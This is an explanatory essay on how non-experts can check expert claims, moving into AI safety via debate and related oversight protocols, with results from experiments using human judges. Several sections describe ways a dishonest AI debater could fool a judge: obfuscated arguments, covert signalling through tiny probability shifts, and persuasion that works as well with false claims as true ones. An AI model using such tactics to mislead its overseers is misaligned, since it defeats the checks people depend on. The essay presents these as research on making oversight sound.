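Laypeople sometimes do better. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict which of 27 social-science findings other researchers had replicated, meaning they repeated the study and got the same result. Roughly half had been replicated. Participants who read only a short, plain description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who also learned how strong the original evidence was were right 67% of the time.

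Laypeople's 59% accuracy is only modestly better than guessing. If a layperson is right 59% of the time whether or not a finding replicates, her prediction that it will replicate should move someone who began at 50% only to 59%. Researchers who bet on replications of 103 findings in four similar projects were right about 73% of the time. The projects tested different sets of findings, so the gap is only a rough guide to what training adds.

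These participants were judging claims about people, and everyone has decades of experience with people. One project Hoogeveen's team drew on failed to replicate the claim that seeing a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* makes people less religious. A reader needs no statistics to find that claim surprising, and surprising results in social science are less likely to hold up. Laypeople have no comparable experience of how corrosion weakens a slender steel leg, so their sense of what is surprising would presumably help them much less there. It could also mislead them, as it does when people first hear about relativity.

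The researchers had also made the task easier by choosing the 27 studies, describing each one fairly and asking a question with two possible answers. Experts had calculated the summary of the evidence that produced the gain from 59% to 67%. Aslett's participants, by contrast, had to find their own evidence among sites written to persuade them. Scharrer's readers saw a single argument for each claim, which somebody else had chosen and simplified.

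This makes the result for the missing control group less puzzling. People already ask "Compared with what?" about sale prices and diets, so they have the rule they need. Few people have a reason in daily life to ask whether an interviewer knew what answer the researchers hoped for.

### Should people do their own research?

Someone who knows these results might conclude that laypeople should leave research to experts, but the slogan "do your own research" recommends the opposite. Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, take it as advice to answer a question without depending on other people's answers. The earliest source they know of is Bill Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist. Cooper believed that a secret group was planning to help aliens enslave humanity, and he told his followers to believe nothing until their own research had proved it. Immanuel Velikovsky,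 whose theories had convinced the young Scott Alexander, instead advised his readers to leave research to him.

People also use the slogan "do your own research" to avoid giving evidence when asked for it, which leaves the other person to do the work. Ballantyne and colleagues note that the phrase often ends online arguments. They think it is more than a trick, though, because people who use it often value evidence and independence. Telling them to stop may therefore sound like an attack on those values and make them more determined.

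Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, argues that the trouble lies in the activity itself and not in lazy versions of it. He cites studies of online groups whose members work hard. Some groups that opposed masks during the pandemic ran tutorials on analysing data, and banned links to outsiders' interpretations so that members would look at the raw figures. He gives two reasons why such people often lose knowledge:

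1. They are likely to end up with false beliefs. Even a neuroscientist who studies adults may be unable to judge a claim about how children's brains develop. A layperson finds many plausible claims and rebuttals, and has no reliable way to choose between them.
2. Even if she ends up with a true belief, she has also collected objections that she can't answer. Before she began, she could believe the experts on good grounds. Now she has met a dozen arguments against them, and her grounds are weaker.

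Some experimental evidence supports the first worry. Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning asked people to diagnose invented diseases from patients' symptoms and told them after each case whether they were right. The beginners were suitably unsure at first, but after a few cases their confidence had risen much faster than their accuracy.

Levy recommends "shallow research", which means reading reliable sources written for non-experts to decide whom to trust. For example, someone who comes across David Irving's denial of the Holocaust should read a book by the historian Richard Evans rather than search through German archives. Levy thinks deeper research is still worth doing to gain understanding, provided people do it "dogmatically", meaning that they expect to be unable to confirm the experts' view and give little weight to anything that seems to count against it.

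This may be good advice for someone reading about vaccines on the internet, but following it doesn't verify the claim. A person who has resolved not to change her mind would end with the same belief whether or not it was true. Levy's two kinds of research also leave out some useful enquiries, such as asking the city whether it has repaired a bridge.

In 2022 Andrew Buzzell and Regina Rini raised a different objection, that nobody can rely entirely on themselves, and they called the attempt "epistemic superheroism". There is far too much information for one person to sort, so everyone depends on others, including search engines and the people they follow, to select it. A person who thinks she has stopped trusting anyone usually still trusts others without noticing. Members of the anti-mask groups who analysed the raw figures, for example, relied on the group's tutorials and on whoever had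 collected the data. The argument counts against total self-reliance, but it leaves open whether someone who accepts that she must trust others for most things can usefully check a few things herself.

In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) accepts that relying on experts is nearly always the better way to get a correct answer. In one of his examples, Stan hears on the radio that the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky had so many assists that he would still hold the record for career points if he had never scored a goal. Stan could add up the records of every match himself, but he would waste his time and might well miscount. In another example, Luna could try to work out the chemical formula of caffeine instead of asking a chemist, but she would probably get it wrong.

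The choice is often less stark than that. In a minute, Stan could look up Gretzky's 1,963 assists and the 1,921 points of Jaromír Jágr, the player with the next most points. He would still be trusting whoever compiled the totals, but he would catch a presenter who had misremembered the claim.

Matheson thinks novices should think some questions through anyway because of what they gain besides the answer. *Inquiring for yourself for others* (Winokur, 2025) lists these gains, which include understanding why something is true, being able to deal with later objections, following what experts disagree about, and learning humility by failing. The ability to deal with objections is the most relevant here, and it conflicts directly with Levy's second worry. Matheson and Levy can both be right, but about different people. Someone who has met an objection and found the answer is better off than before,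 while someone who stopped reading just after the objection is worse off. Starting on a subject is therefore a risk for someone who doesn't have time to finish.

Winokur adds that someone who watches a friend stop at each step and ask whether there is any evidence for it may pick up the habit, which works in any subject. He limits this claim to cases where the friend is good at this and the question is easy enough for a novice to make progress. Those conditions exclude much of what people call doing their own research, and a listener who lacks the skill may not be able to tell whether her friend has it.

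### What it costs to trace one belief to the data

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a demanding version of lay research in his 2021 essay *Minimal-Trust Investigations*. He takes most of his beliefs on trust. For example, he brushes his teeth twice a day but has never read a study on whether it works. For a few claims, though, he has suspended his trust in other people's conclusions and tried to understand the case for and against each claim himself.

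Karnofsky's main example is the claim that giving people insecticide-treated bed nets saves children from dying of malaria. Much of the evidence comes from a 2004 review by Christian Lengeler for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. Five randomised trials in Africa had measured child deaths, and overall the nets reduced them by about 17%, or 5.5 deaths a year for every 1,000 children protected. Someone who trusted Cochrane could stop there, but Karnofsky also examined the studies themselves and asked whether their results would still apply to nets that a charity hands out now.

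That question matters because the trials took place in the 1980s and 1990s. If a 17% reduction saves 5.5 children in 1,000, about 32 in 1,000 would otherwise have died each year. If the death rate has since halved for other reasons, the same nets would save about 2.7. If mosquitoes' growing resistance to the insecticide has also made the nets half as effective, they would save about 1.4, a quarter of the original figure. These changes wouldn't make the trials wrong, so a reader who checked only whether the trials' conclusions followed from their data would miss them. Karnofsky looked for ways the world might have changed since the trials, and someone without a medical degree can think of some of them.

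However, he was not an ordinary layperson, because he researched charities for a living and had colleagues to help. He says such investigations take so much time that he has done them for only a few of his beliefs. If each took 200 hours, a person with five free hours a week could finish about one a year.

The investigation also stopped well short of direct observation. Anyone relying on a trial report has to trust that the researchers assigned villages to nets at random, that fieldworkers recorded the deaths correctly and that nobody invented the results. Karnofsky calls the method "minimal-trust" because he doesn't think the need for trust can be eliminated. His chain of reasons now ended at the trial researchers' description of what they did instead of at a reviewer's conclusion. That is a real gain, because a reader can question a description in ways that she can't question a bare conclusion.

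He thinks the main benefit of these investigations is learning whom to trust about everything else. The reasoning resembles Goldman's argument about track records. Suppose a layperson picks three of an organisation's claims at random, traces each to the data, and finds that all three hold up. An organisation that was right only half the time would pass that test 12.5% of the time, so she has good evidence that this one does better. But an organisation that was right 90% of the time would pass 73% of the time, so even after three years of evenings spent checking, she couldn't tell it from one that was always right.

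## Can a judge who knows less check a claim by having it argued over?

A layperson who can't spend 200 hours tracing a claim to the data can have experts investigate it and argue over the results in front of her. Courts work this way, and mock jurors were more likely to side with the better research after a lawyer had attacked the weaker research. In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explored how far this idea could go by imagining a user who knows very little about a complicated subject and has little time to think about it. The experts she consults don't care about her or the truth, and she controls only what they are rewarded for. He asked whether she could still make decisions nearly as good as the ones the experts would make if they cared.

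The judge might be a consumer choosing a pension, or an undergraduate who has to predict the result of a new physics experiment. Christiano made the experts indifferent to the truth because he was thinking of AI systems. Developers choose what to reward during training, but they can't assume that the system cares whether its answers are true. If they reward convincing explanations, they may get ones that are convincing but wrong.

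He suggested trying this with people first, which requires only a few experts, a judge and a hard question. But success with people might not carry over to AI. Human experts often argue politely even when being impolite would help them, they may be poor liars, and they think in ways the judge finds familiar.

The simplest scheme is to ask one expert for a recommendation, ask a second to argue against it, and reward whichever the user finds more persuasive. The second expert then has a reason to reveal whatever the first left out. But the user has to hear the whole argument, and she may not understand the points that matter most.

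### Betting on what the judge will think

Suppose Alice and Bob are experts who disagree, and each wants to convince Judy, who knows less than they do. Christiano proposed using bets to save Judy time.

1. Judy offers both of them an even bet. Whoever she ends up agreeing with gets $100, and the other pays $100. If Bob refuses, he presumably expects to lose, so Judy can side with Alice without hearing the argument.
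2. If both accept, she offers worse odds. Suppose each is willing to risk $200 to win $100, which is a fair bet for someone with a two-thirds chance of winning. They can't both have that chance. Judy takes both bets, collects $200 from the loser and pays the winner $100, so she makes $100 whatever she decides.
3. She raises the stakes, which makes bluffing expensive. If Alice and Bob end up willing to bet at nearly the same odds, such as 70% for Alice, Judy can use that figure without hearing them. If they still disagree, her guaranteed profit eventually pays for her time, and she listens and decides.
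4. While they argue, Alice and Bob rely on smaller claims, such as that a certain study is worthless. Each can dispute the other's claims, and Judy settles those disputes by the same kind of betting.

Suppose Bob lies about how many trees there are in North America. Alice can ask for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, then for smaller and smaller areas, until they disagree about the number of trees on one hill. Judy can settle that, so Bob would lose money by betting on the lie.

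For long arguments, Christiano replaces dollars with points that are each worth a minute of Judy's attention. With N similar claims, each stake should be at most about 1/√N of the total points, so that luck doesn't decide the outcome. With 600 points and 100 claims, each stake could be 60 points, so ten hours of Judy's time could back up 100 claims that would each take an hour to settle.

However, Alice and Bob are betting on what Judy will believe, not on what is true. Mock jurors gave too much weight to a study with a confound, and experts who expected Judy to make the same mistake would bet on the confounded study. Betting therefore saves Judy time without improving her judgement. Her judgement improves only if the argument breaks down into claims that she can judge better than the original claim.

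### Checking an answer is cheaper than finding it

You can find the factors of 2,021 by dividing it by each prime number in turn, but the first 13 primes fail before 43 works. Someone who is told that 43 × 47 = 2,021 can confirm it with one multiplication.

If Alice tells Judy the total of 1,024 numbers, Judy would have to add them all up again to check it alone, but Bob can save her most of that work. Alice states the total of the first 512 numbers and the total of the last 512, and Judy checks that the two add up to the grand total. If the grand total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it into two groups of 256 and states their totals, and they continue in the same way. After ten rounds they reach a single number, which Judy looks up in the list, having done ten additions instead of 1,023.

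Bob has to work much harder than Judy, because he needs to add up the numbers himself to know which half is wrong. If he doesn't bother, or picks a correct half by mistake, Judy will accept a false total. Alice's victory is therefore evidence for her total only if Bob was able and willing to find any error in it.

### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having two of them debate before a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as a question for experiment.

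In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that a faster passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side gives up because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows only one line of argument, without hearing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, and relies on both debaters to have chosen their best arguments.

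A debate could help the driver, who had no way to notice that the engineer had left out the weight of the bridge. An opponent who wanted to win would point out the omission, and she could then see for herself that the weight wasn't in the calculation. But if both debaters had learned engineering from the same sources, as two copies of one AI system would have, they might both leave out the same thing.

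Irving and colleagues also asked which questions a debate could settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Without help, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If someone proposes an answer with supporting evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as what the factors of 2,021 are. Each further round of reply and counter-reply may add harder questions. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

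One example is how many prime numbers there are below some 100-digit number. Alice gives a count for the whole range and for its lower half, and Bob names a half whose count is wrong. They repeat this on that half, and after about 330 rounds only one number is left, which the judge tests to see if it is prime. But no computer could compute Alice's first count, because the best method Irving and colleagues knew of would take around 10⁵⁰ steps.

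Their theorem avoids this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes the judge applies her rule without mistakes. They called the theorem an analogy, not a prediction about real systems. They also pointed out that the judge must be able to see the deciding fact. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is no use if the coin stays hidden.

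### When nobody can find the faulty step

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to win if debaters don't have unlimited computing power. Barnes had been testing debate with people in place of AI systems. She told Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI safety research, that people who knew physics debated the answers to physics problems. The judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and knew little physics. The debaters looked for ways to win dishonestly, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

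Some rule changes worked well. With AI systems, for example, a judge could question a copy of a debater saved from earlier in the debate. The copy would have no record of what came later, so a debater who had changed its story would risk being contradicted by its own copy. But the researchers found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which a debater supports a wrong answer with a long series of plausible steps. An equally able opponent could be sure the answer was wrong without being able to say which step was. In a debate about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater could only doubt each part of the argument equally, as if she knew nothing except that the conclusion was false.

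The halving scheme needs somebody who can say which half contains an error. If only one number in the list is wrong and Bob has to guess, he has a 50% chance in each round of picking the half that contains it, so he reaches that number once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts. Judy will nearly always end up looking at a correct number.

In a real sum, Bob can find the wrong half by adding. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which he can't. Take a number that is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and a widely used form of encryption is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Both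 debaters know that at least one range must contain a factor, but neither can find out which. Bob knows about the quick test, but the rules only let him choose one of Alice's ranges to examine.

An outsider might find it odd to argue for a prime in that way. The arguments about physics were more worrying because the judges saw nothing suspicious in them. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the mistakes.

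Judy can't solve the problem by siding with Bob whenever he says that there is a mistake somewhere, because he could say the same about a long argument for something true. If she always believes him, she will reject every long argument, but if she always insists that he identify the faulty step, she will accept obfuscated arguments.

Alice and Bob could instead debate whether Alice's argument is the obfuscated kind. But Bob may know only from long experience that Alice has set up the problem in a messy way, and he may be unable to prove it to Judy. Barnes told Filan that debate is at best an inefficient way to draw out this kind of knowledge. If a debater relies on a rule of thumb because the rule fitted all of the debater's training data, nobody can check that it did without going through the data.

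### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument in small steps. Bob can then check each step, and the judge rules only on the one he objects to. The paper proves that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets. If an AI system drafted a long contract, for example, a person would need to look at only a few sentences.

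The theorem assumes that the reasoning can be put in a form that careful people could check completely, given enough time, so it doesn't cover an experienced inspector's unease about a bridge. The version that allows for variation in human judgements also assumes that small errors in individual steps have only a limited effect on the result.

Even when those assumptions hold, writing everything down can take an enormous amount of work. A system that had written a large program would have to explain how and why every piece worked before anyone asked a question. In the original scheme, Alice could expand only the parts that Bob challenged.

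*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is about the judge's work instead. It reports that the amount of a debate she must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length roughly doubles her reading. But the result builds on the 2018 model, in which the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help Bob find a faulty step.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

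In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob no longer has to find the mistake and instead says how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his figure is too high or too low. She earns points in proportion to the size of his error if she is right, and loses points if she is wrong.

Suppose Alice's argument has 20 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives every step a 95% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step and says that 95% is too low, she gains 0.05 points 19 times out of 20 and loses 0.95 points the other time. On average she gains

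0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0

Her obfuscated argument has earned her nothing. If all 20 steps are true and she knows it, she gains 0.05 points every time.

Those 0.05 points are a small reward for being right, because Bob can deny her conclusion while doubting each step only slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ is better. When all 20 steps must hold, ρ is 20, so errors of 2% per step could add up to 40%.

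Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this protocol:

- An honest Alice can come out ahead against any Bob, provided that she has a stable argument and can correctly answer every smaller claim in it.
- Against any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can limit her winnings, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated, with computing effort comparable to hers.

The protocol therefore errs on the side of caution. The judge will reject a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable, but Alice can't gain by using an unstable argument for a false claim.

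The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so she might still get away with a particular lie. Bob's best strategy depends on hers. Each claim she adds to a round multiplies his work by at least eight, so she can make only a few per round.

The paper's own history shows how hard proofs are to check. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors.

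### Checking at random

Those three and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this protocol, Bob doesn't have to estimate anything. Alice breaks up her claim and says which of the smaller claims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of the smaller claims at random for her to defend in the same way. At the bottom level, a human judge decides.

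Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 really do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding one she lied about, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice had said that only 50 did, she might be lying about just one, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol makes her lose in that case, even if she is telling the truth.

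Checking a paper may also require breaking it up. If an argument has d levels, each with stability ρ, one run has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of catching a false claim.

| How each claim splits | Levels | Smallest claims in total | Chance that one run catches a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 must contain a majority that is true | 1 | 99 | at least 1 in 4 |
| 66 of 99 must contain a majority that is true | 3 | 970,299 | at least 1 in 64 |
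| Two halves, both of which must be true | 10 | 1,024 | at least 1 in 1,024 |

Bob's guesses are no better than going through the whole list in the halving scheme, but with three levels of papers, about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching Alice, far less work than checking nearly a million claims.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and that this holds for every question, not just on average. An honest Alice still needs a stable argument and the ability to answer every part of it. They call the protocol "instance optimal" because they also prove that no other method can find a flawed claim with substantially fewer than ρᵈ human judgements. That limit assumes that the method can ask people for judgements but can't examine how they reach them. Under this limit, a long argument in which every step must hold still takes many human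 judgements to check, however well the debate is designed, unless someone can tell where the mistake is.

Both protocols also rely on the judge being able to tell when the smaller claims, if true, would settle the larger one. The driver couldn't do this with the engineer's calculation. The rule about published papers has a similar weakness, because 66 papers that copied one mistaken source would satisfy it.

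### Questioning a single AI

Most people who use an AI system don't have a second one arguing against it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove that one system is sometimes enough. According to Li and colleagues, the method in that paper works when errors in a small fraction of the human judgements wouldn't change the result, or when the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern.

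All these theorems treat whatever the human judge says as correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption in a September 2026 analysis of one person questioning one AI system. Each round of questioning has two error bounds:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

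A false claim then passes a round with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check. She accepts it once it has passed enough checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below a limit she chose in advance. If she runs out of time first, she rejects it. Explanations she can't check may help her choose her next question, but they don't count as evidence, however eloquent the system is.

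Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time, as a well-known test of whether large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly does. Suppose also that the judge carries out 95% of checks correctly and that the system always answers her questions properly.

| Checks the claim must pass | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 53% | at least 95% |
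| 5 | at most 4% | at least 77% |
| 10 | at most 0.2% | at least 60% |

More checks make the judge less likely to accept a false claim, but each one gives her another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If she carried out 99% of checks correctly, five checks would keep the chance of each error below 5%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit on false acceptances holds whatever answers the system gives and however it adapts them. The chance that a true claim is accepted is at least the product, over all rounds, of q, the chance that the system answers adequately, and c, the chance that the person checks correctly. Neither result requires the rounds to be independent. But somebody has to supply q and c for each use, and the paper's simulations used a second AI system in place of the person, so they don't measure c for real people.

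Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as Lee's keynote not overlapping with Lee's panel, and checks requirements at random against the original records. If one of 20 requirements is broken, each check has a one-in-20 chance of finding it. Even if she made no mistakes, she would need 59 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements once would be better. Random checks save work when a false claim has to be false in many places, as with the 66 papers, or when each check tests many things at once.

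Unlike the organiser, the driver can't write a complete list of requirements, so she has no value for q. If her list for the bridge left out corrosion, a corroded bridge could pass every check.

### Accurate statements that still mislead

A debate can lead the judge to the right verdict and still leave them with a wrong impression of something else. A debater might correctly show that a drug works but cite only trials run by one company, leaving the judge with a good opinion of that company too. The debater said nothing false, and nobody asked the judge whether the company was trustworthy.

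*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom in the version of the 2023 protocol that allows human judgements to vary. In that version, a debater states the probability of each step and isn't penalised for small inaccuracies. It can therefore shift its figures slightly in one direction to signal something unrelated to the question. Suppose it raises the probability of a "yes" from 50% to 51% in each of 10,000 steps. Nobody would notice the change in any one step, but it produces about 100 extra yeses, twice the typical random variation. Holland and colleagues prove that a debater can convey a substantial amount of information this way while hardly changing its chance of winning.

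As a remedy, they propose letting the opponent object to a run of figures that all lean the same way. A judge who looks at 100 steps together can detect a bias about a tenth as large as the smallest she could detect in one step, but she has to do more work.

The theorem measures how much information reaches the judge, not whether she notices it or draws a false conclusion from it. The information could be true and useful. The paper's argument that framing can mislead a judge is plausible, but it rests on what we know about people, not on the proof. A judge can partly protect herself by writing down the question before the debate starts and treating anything else she comes to believe during it as a claim nobody has argued against.

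## What have experiments with human judges found?

Most proofs about debate assume a judge who makes no mistakes. To test how well real people judge, researchers give them a question they can't answer reliably, show them arguments from a person or AI system that knows more, and compare their verdicts with the right answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran one of the newest tests, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on subjects most people know little about, such as quantum computers and pictures of black holes. In one condition, 92 people chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate in which two copies of the AI system Claude Opus 4.5 each defended a different statement, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41% to 58%.

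Another 80 people took part in a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

Guessing would give 50%, so the debate group started out unusually badly. With groups this small, the final gap between 58% and 49% could also easily be luck. Better evidence comes from who changed their minds:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
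|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

After a debate, judges who had been wrong were about three times as likely to switch answers as judges who had been right. After a consultancy, judges switched about equally often whether they had been right or wrong. Yet consultancy raised their average confidence more (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than debate did (from 58 to 68).

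About half of the debate judges began with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement.

Carro and colleagues also took majority votes among groups of three judges who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% afterwards. Three independent judges who are each right 58% of the time would reach a correct majority 62% of the time, so voting helped about as much as expected. In another condition, judges discussed the debate with each other before answering again, which didn't help.

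No outside expert checked the statements, and at least one pair is doubtful. The statement labelled true was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The one labelled false was that it paid for research into such flights and then lost interest because they weren't viable. But the US government paid Boeing to design a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971, so a judge who chose the second statement may have been relying on real knowledge of the subject.

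The study's title makes the AI judges' results sound somewhat worse than they were. After debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both were far more accurate than the human judges, probably because their training data included the facts, which left little to correct. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is no better than guessing.

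### When the only adviser is wrong

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to assess claims such as "homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks". In 448 debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim, citing sources, and answered the judge's questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in these sessions, and went from 61% to 60% in 448 consultancy sessions.

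AI judges did as well as the human judges or better. GPT-4o and similar systems were right 70% of the time after debates, and 79% when the researchers gave them personas that imitated the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs. Carro and colleagues didn't find a similar advantage when they assigned beliefs to AI judges, so the benefit of personas may depend on the subject or on how researchers write them.

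The average for consultancy hides two large effects that cancel out. Rahman and colleagues' figures can be regrouped by whether the adviser was arguing for the truth:

| The adviser argued for | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it. The adviser chose which evidence to mention, and no one else was there to present the rest. Judges could ask questions, but only ones they thought of themselves.

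The adviser in these experiments is wrong half the time because the researchers make it so. Suppose judges reacted in the same way to an adviser who was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy would be

0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.37 ≈ 0.70

This is as good as the debate. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, judges would reach 79%, when always agreeing with it would have given them 90%. These figures are rough, because people might trust an adviser more if they knew its record. But they show that debate's advantage over consultancy depends heavily on how often a lone adviser would be wrong.

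### Style, order and belief

Debaters can also sway judges through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI-written debates about four detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. The judges hadn't read the stories. When one side argued in a style meant to exploit common biases, verdicts moved about 9 percentage points towards that side, averaged across debates where it accused the real culprit and debates where it accused an innocent person. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary debates.

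Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but that side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the two stories in which it spoke first may have been easier.

An earlier study with an AI judge, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), found that the debater who spoke second had the advantage. The study mainly tested whether AI systems argue better for positions they already hold. The researchers gave four systems moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, repeated and reworded each question, and kept the 145 on which every system stuck to its answer. In debates on those questions, all four were more persuasive when defending their own answer than when defending the opposite one.

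Oddly, when another AI system compared single arguments without seeing the debate, it usually rated arguments that a debating system had made against its own answer as clearer and more relevant. The study couldn't measure whether the judge was right, because the questions had no correct answers.

If the finding holds for factual questions, lies would be easier for judges to catch than sincere mistakes. A debater that knows its claim is false would argue at a disadvantage, but a system that has learned something false would have the same advantage defending it as it has defending the truth.

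### Why persuasive power is a problem

The best evidence on how persuasive AI systems have become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint that the researchers later extended. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages about it with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

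The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's ratings by about 8 points and the AI systems moved them by about 13. After 43 of the debaters received eight hours of coaching on how the AI had beaten them, the AI was still more persuasive. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, an AI system increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

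The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A listener who might check one doubtful claim can't check 37 in 15 minutes.

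This is a problem for any method that accepts a claim because a judge found it convincing. Suppose an ordinary speaker can convince a judge of 40% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If he convinces her of a claim she thought was 50% likely to be true, she should raise her confidence to 67%. If a much more persuasive speaker can convince her of 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, she should raise her confidence in the same claim only to 53% when he convinces her, even though she may feel just as sure and he is no less honest than the first speaker.

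In a debate, both sides have the same persuasive power, so its effects might cancel out. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that making AI debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, presumably because the debater with the right answer had better arguments available. Hackenburg's participants heard only one side, so those results apply more to consultancy than to debate. But training for persuasion can teach debaters to exploit the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' 2026 review of earlier work, one team found this when it trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI judge, although the judge's accuracy also rose.

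The AI's persuasive effect shrank from about 13 points to 2 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. This fading helps someone who can wait before making up her mind, but a judge who gives her verdict at the end of the debate decides when the effect is strongest.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

People who ask an AI system a question usually get one answer with an explanation, which is close to a consultancy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how such explanations affect whether people follow the AI's advice. When the AI's advice was right, an explanation raised the share of people who followed it from 70% to 75%. When the advice was wrong, 40% of people overruled it if it came without an explanation and 38% if it came with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

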